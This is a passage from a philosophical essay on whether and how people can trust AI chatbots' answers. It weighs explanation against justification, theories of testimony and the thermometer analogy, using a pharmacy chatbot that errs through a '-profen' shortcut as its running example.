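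Babic and colleagues think common methods of explaining a decision after it is made fail to find the reasons that motivated it. One such method, LIME, builds a simple model that gives the same result as the original in a particular case. If a bank's algorithm refuses Steve a loan, LIME might indicate that a higher income would have changed the decision. But another applicant, Stacey, would get a different simple model, because no single simple model matches the original in every case. They therefore call LIME's account a rationalization. They also dismiss, much more briefly, attempts to reveal a model's internal workings. But experiments that change those workings and predict the effect, like the swap from Texas to California, can provide better evidence than LIME does.

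A justification, by contrast, can come from looking at the result. They imagine a kidney waiting list that places 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger Black patients in good health. Even without knowing how the algorithm ranked the patients, we could see that this order needs defending and probably can't be defended.

Babic and colleagues support their view with two comparisons. Scientists still don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors and patients have trusted it for decades. They trust medicines like it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. The second comparison is with an American appeal court, where a judge reviewing a trial judge's decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether there were serious legal errors. She doesn't try to find out what really moved the trial judge, even if she suspects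 that he favours the police.

The paracetamol trials and the appeal judge support different kinds of trust. The trials measure how often the drug works and how often it does harm, while the judge assesses the reasons for one decision. The chatbot that looks for "-profen" creates a problem for both kinds of trust.

Clinical trial results apply best to people like those who took part. Similarly, testing the chatbot on ibuprofen, ketoprofen, flurbiprofen and paracetamol gives little evidence about its answers on naproxen. The pharmacy could fix this without any explanation of the chatbot by choosing test questions at random from everything its customers ask. But that wouldn't cover medicines released after the test. If the pharmacy knew about the shortcut, it would know which new medicines to check.

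An appeal would often work well too. If a pharmacist reviewed the answer about naproxen, she would see that the drug raises the risk of bleeding and reject the answer, even if she didn't know about the shortcut. But she could do this only because she already knew the facts. Babic and colleagues point out that an appeal judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them. The chatbot might tell a customer that naproxen doesn't affect bleeding. That would be a good reason if it were true, so a customer who accepted the facts as given would have no grounds to object.

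Babic and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeal judge, and that people can lose trust in an algorithm when they learn that it uses an unreliable process. Evidence of how a decision was made can therefore undermine trust in it, which fits poorly with their claim that mechanistic explanations are neither necessary nor desirable for ethical decisions. The customer doesn't need an explanation of how the chatbot works if a pharmacist checks the reasons for its answer, including the facts. If nobody checks them, she is relying on the chatbot's reliability, and knowing how it works can help the pharmacy judge when it is reliable.

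### A witness or a thermometer?

People learn most of what they know from others and accept it without checking, so a chatbot's answer might justify a belief the way a person's word does. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) describes the main disagreement about it. Suppose a neighbour you have never met tells you the main road is closed. Reductionists say you need some positive reason to think your neighbour is reliable, while anti-reductionists say you can accept a person's word unless you have reason to doubt it.

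Even if a model doesn't believe anything it says, people might still be able to learn from it. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a schoolteacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because it is in the curriculum. Her pupils can learn from her that humans evolved from earlier species. Lackey thinks the speaker's statement must be reliable, whether or not the speaker believes it, and the listener must have some positive reasons to accept it.

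The teacher is still sincere in one sense, because she is trying to teach the curriculum, and her school can hold her to it. Other accounts of testimony require more than reliable statements. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist whom DuVall discusses, thinks a listener should trust a speaker only if the best explanation of the speaker's statement is that the speaker is sincere and competent. If a friend claims to have seen flying saucers, you might wonder whether she is joking. It is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to be joking or sincere.

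DuVall concludes that a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible ordinary testifier. Although an expert's word usually deserves more trust than a stranger's, this conclusion makes more sense if expertise mainly requires competence in a subject, which people can test, while ordinary testimony also requires sincerity.

The alternative is to treat the model as an instrument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. A nurse trusts a thermometer because someone has checked it against known temperatures, and she trusts it only within the range they checked.

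*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* similarly distinguishes reliance on an algorithm's outputs from an "extra factor", the moral motivation behind trust. The instrument account requires only reliance, so it suits present chatbots better. The pharmacy can also use it to decide what evidence to collect. If the chatbot were a witness, anti-reductionism might justify customers in believing it before anyone had tested it, but nobody would trust a new kind of thermometer without testing it first.

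But the comparison with a thermometer has limits. A thermometer that is accurate at 36 and 38 degrees is probably accurate at 37, while a chatbot can be right about ibuprofen and wrong about naproxen. A user can also ask a chatbot for its reasons, as she would ask a witness. If the chatbot says that both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, she can look this up, and if it's true, she has support for the answer that doesn't depend on the chatbot's record.

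### What a community needs

One customer can reasonably rely on a tested instrument that she doesn't understand. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a whole community can't hold all its knowledge this way. People need reliable sources because nobody has time to check everything. Commuters trust a bridge without checking the engineering, and engineers use equations without proving them all. But Hila thinks this works only because some people in the community understand why the equations and standards are right and can revise them when new evidence appears.

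In Hila's view, a language model can pass on what people have already reasoned out, but it has no access to the reasons that make the information well founded. If people then let models do their reasoning, they will have less incentive to learn, and fewer of them will notice mistakes. The models may also get worse, because they depend on people to produce well-reasoned text. Hila grants that a shortage of reliable knowledge could create new incentives for people to reason for themselves.

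The claim that models only pass on existing knowledge now looks too strong, because a model produced the Navier–Stokes proof that Lean accepted in 2026. But someone still had to understand the problem well enough to judge whether the formal statement was the right one, so this example does not refute Hila's point about the community. Hila's prediction that people will learn less is harder to assess, because it rests on a philosophical argument about incentives rather than on measurements of what people learn when they use models.

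The pharmacy example shows why some people have to keep their own understanding of a subject even if all they want from a chatbot is a good record. The pharmacists could count 950 correct answers because they could tell right answers from wrong ones without asking the chatbot. If they stopped learning about drug interactions because the chatbot was usually right, they could still check its answers against a reference book. But the book would be least likely to cover new medicines and rare interactions, so they might mark the chatbot's mistakes about those as correct.
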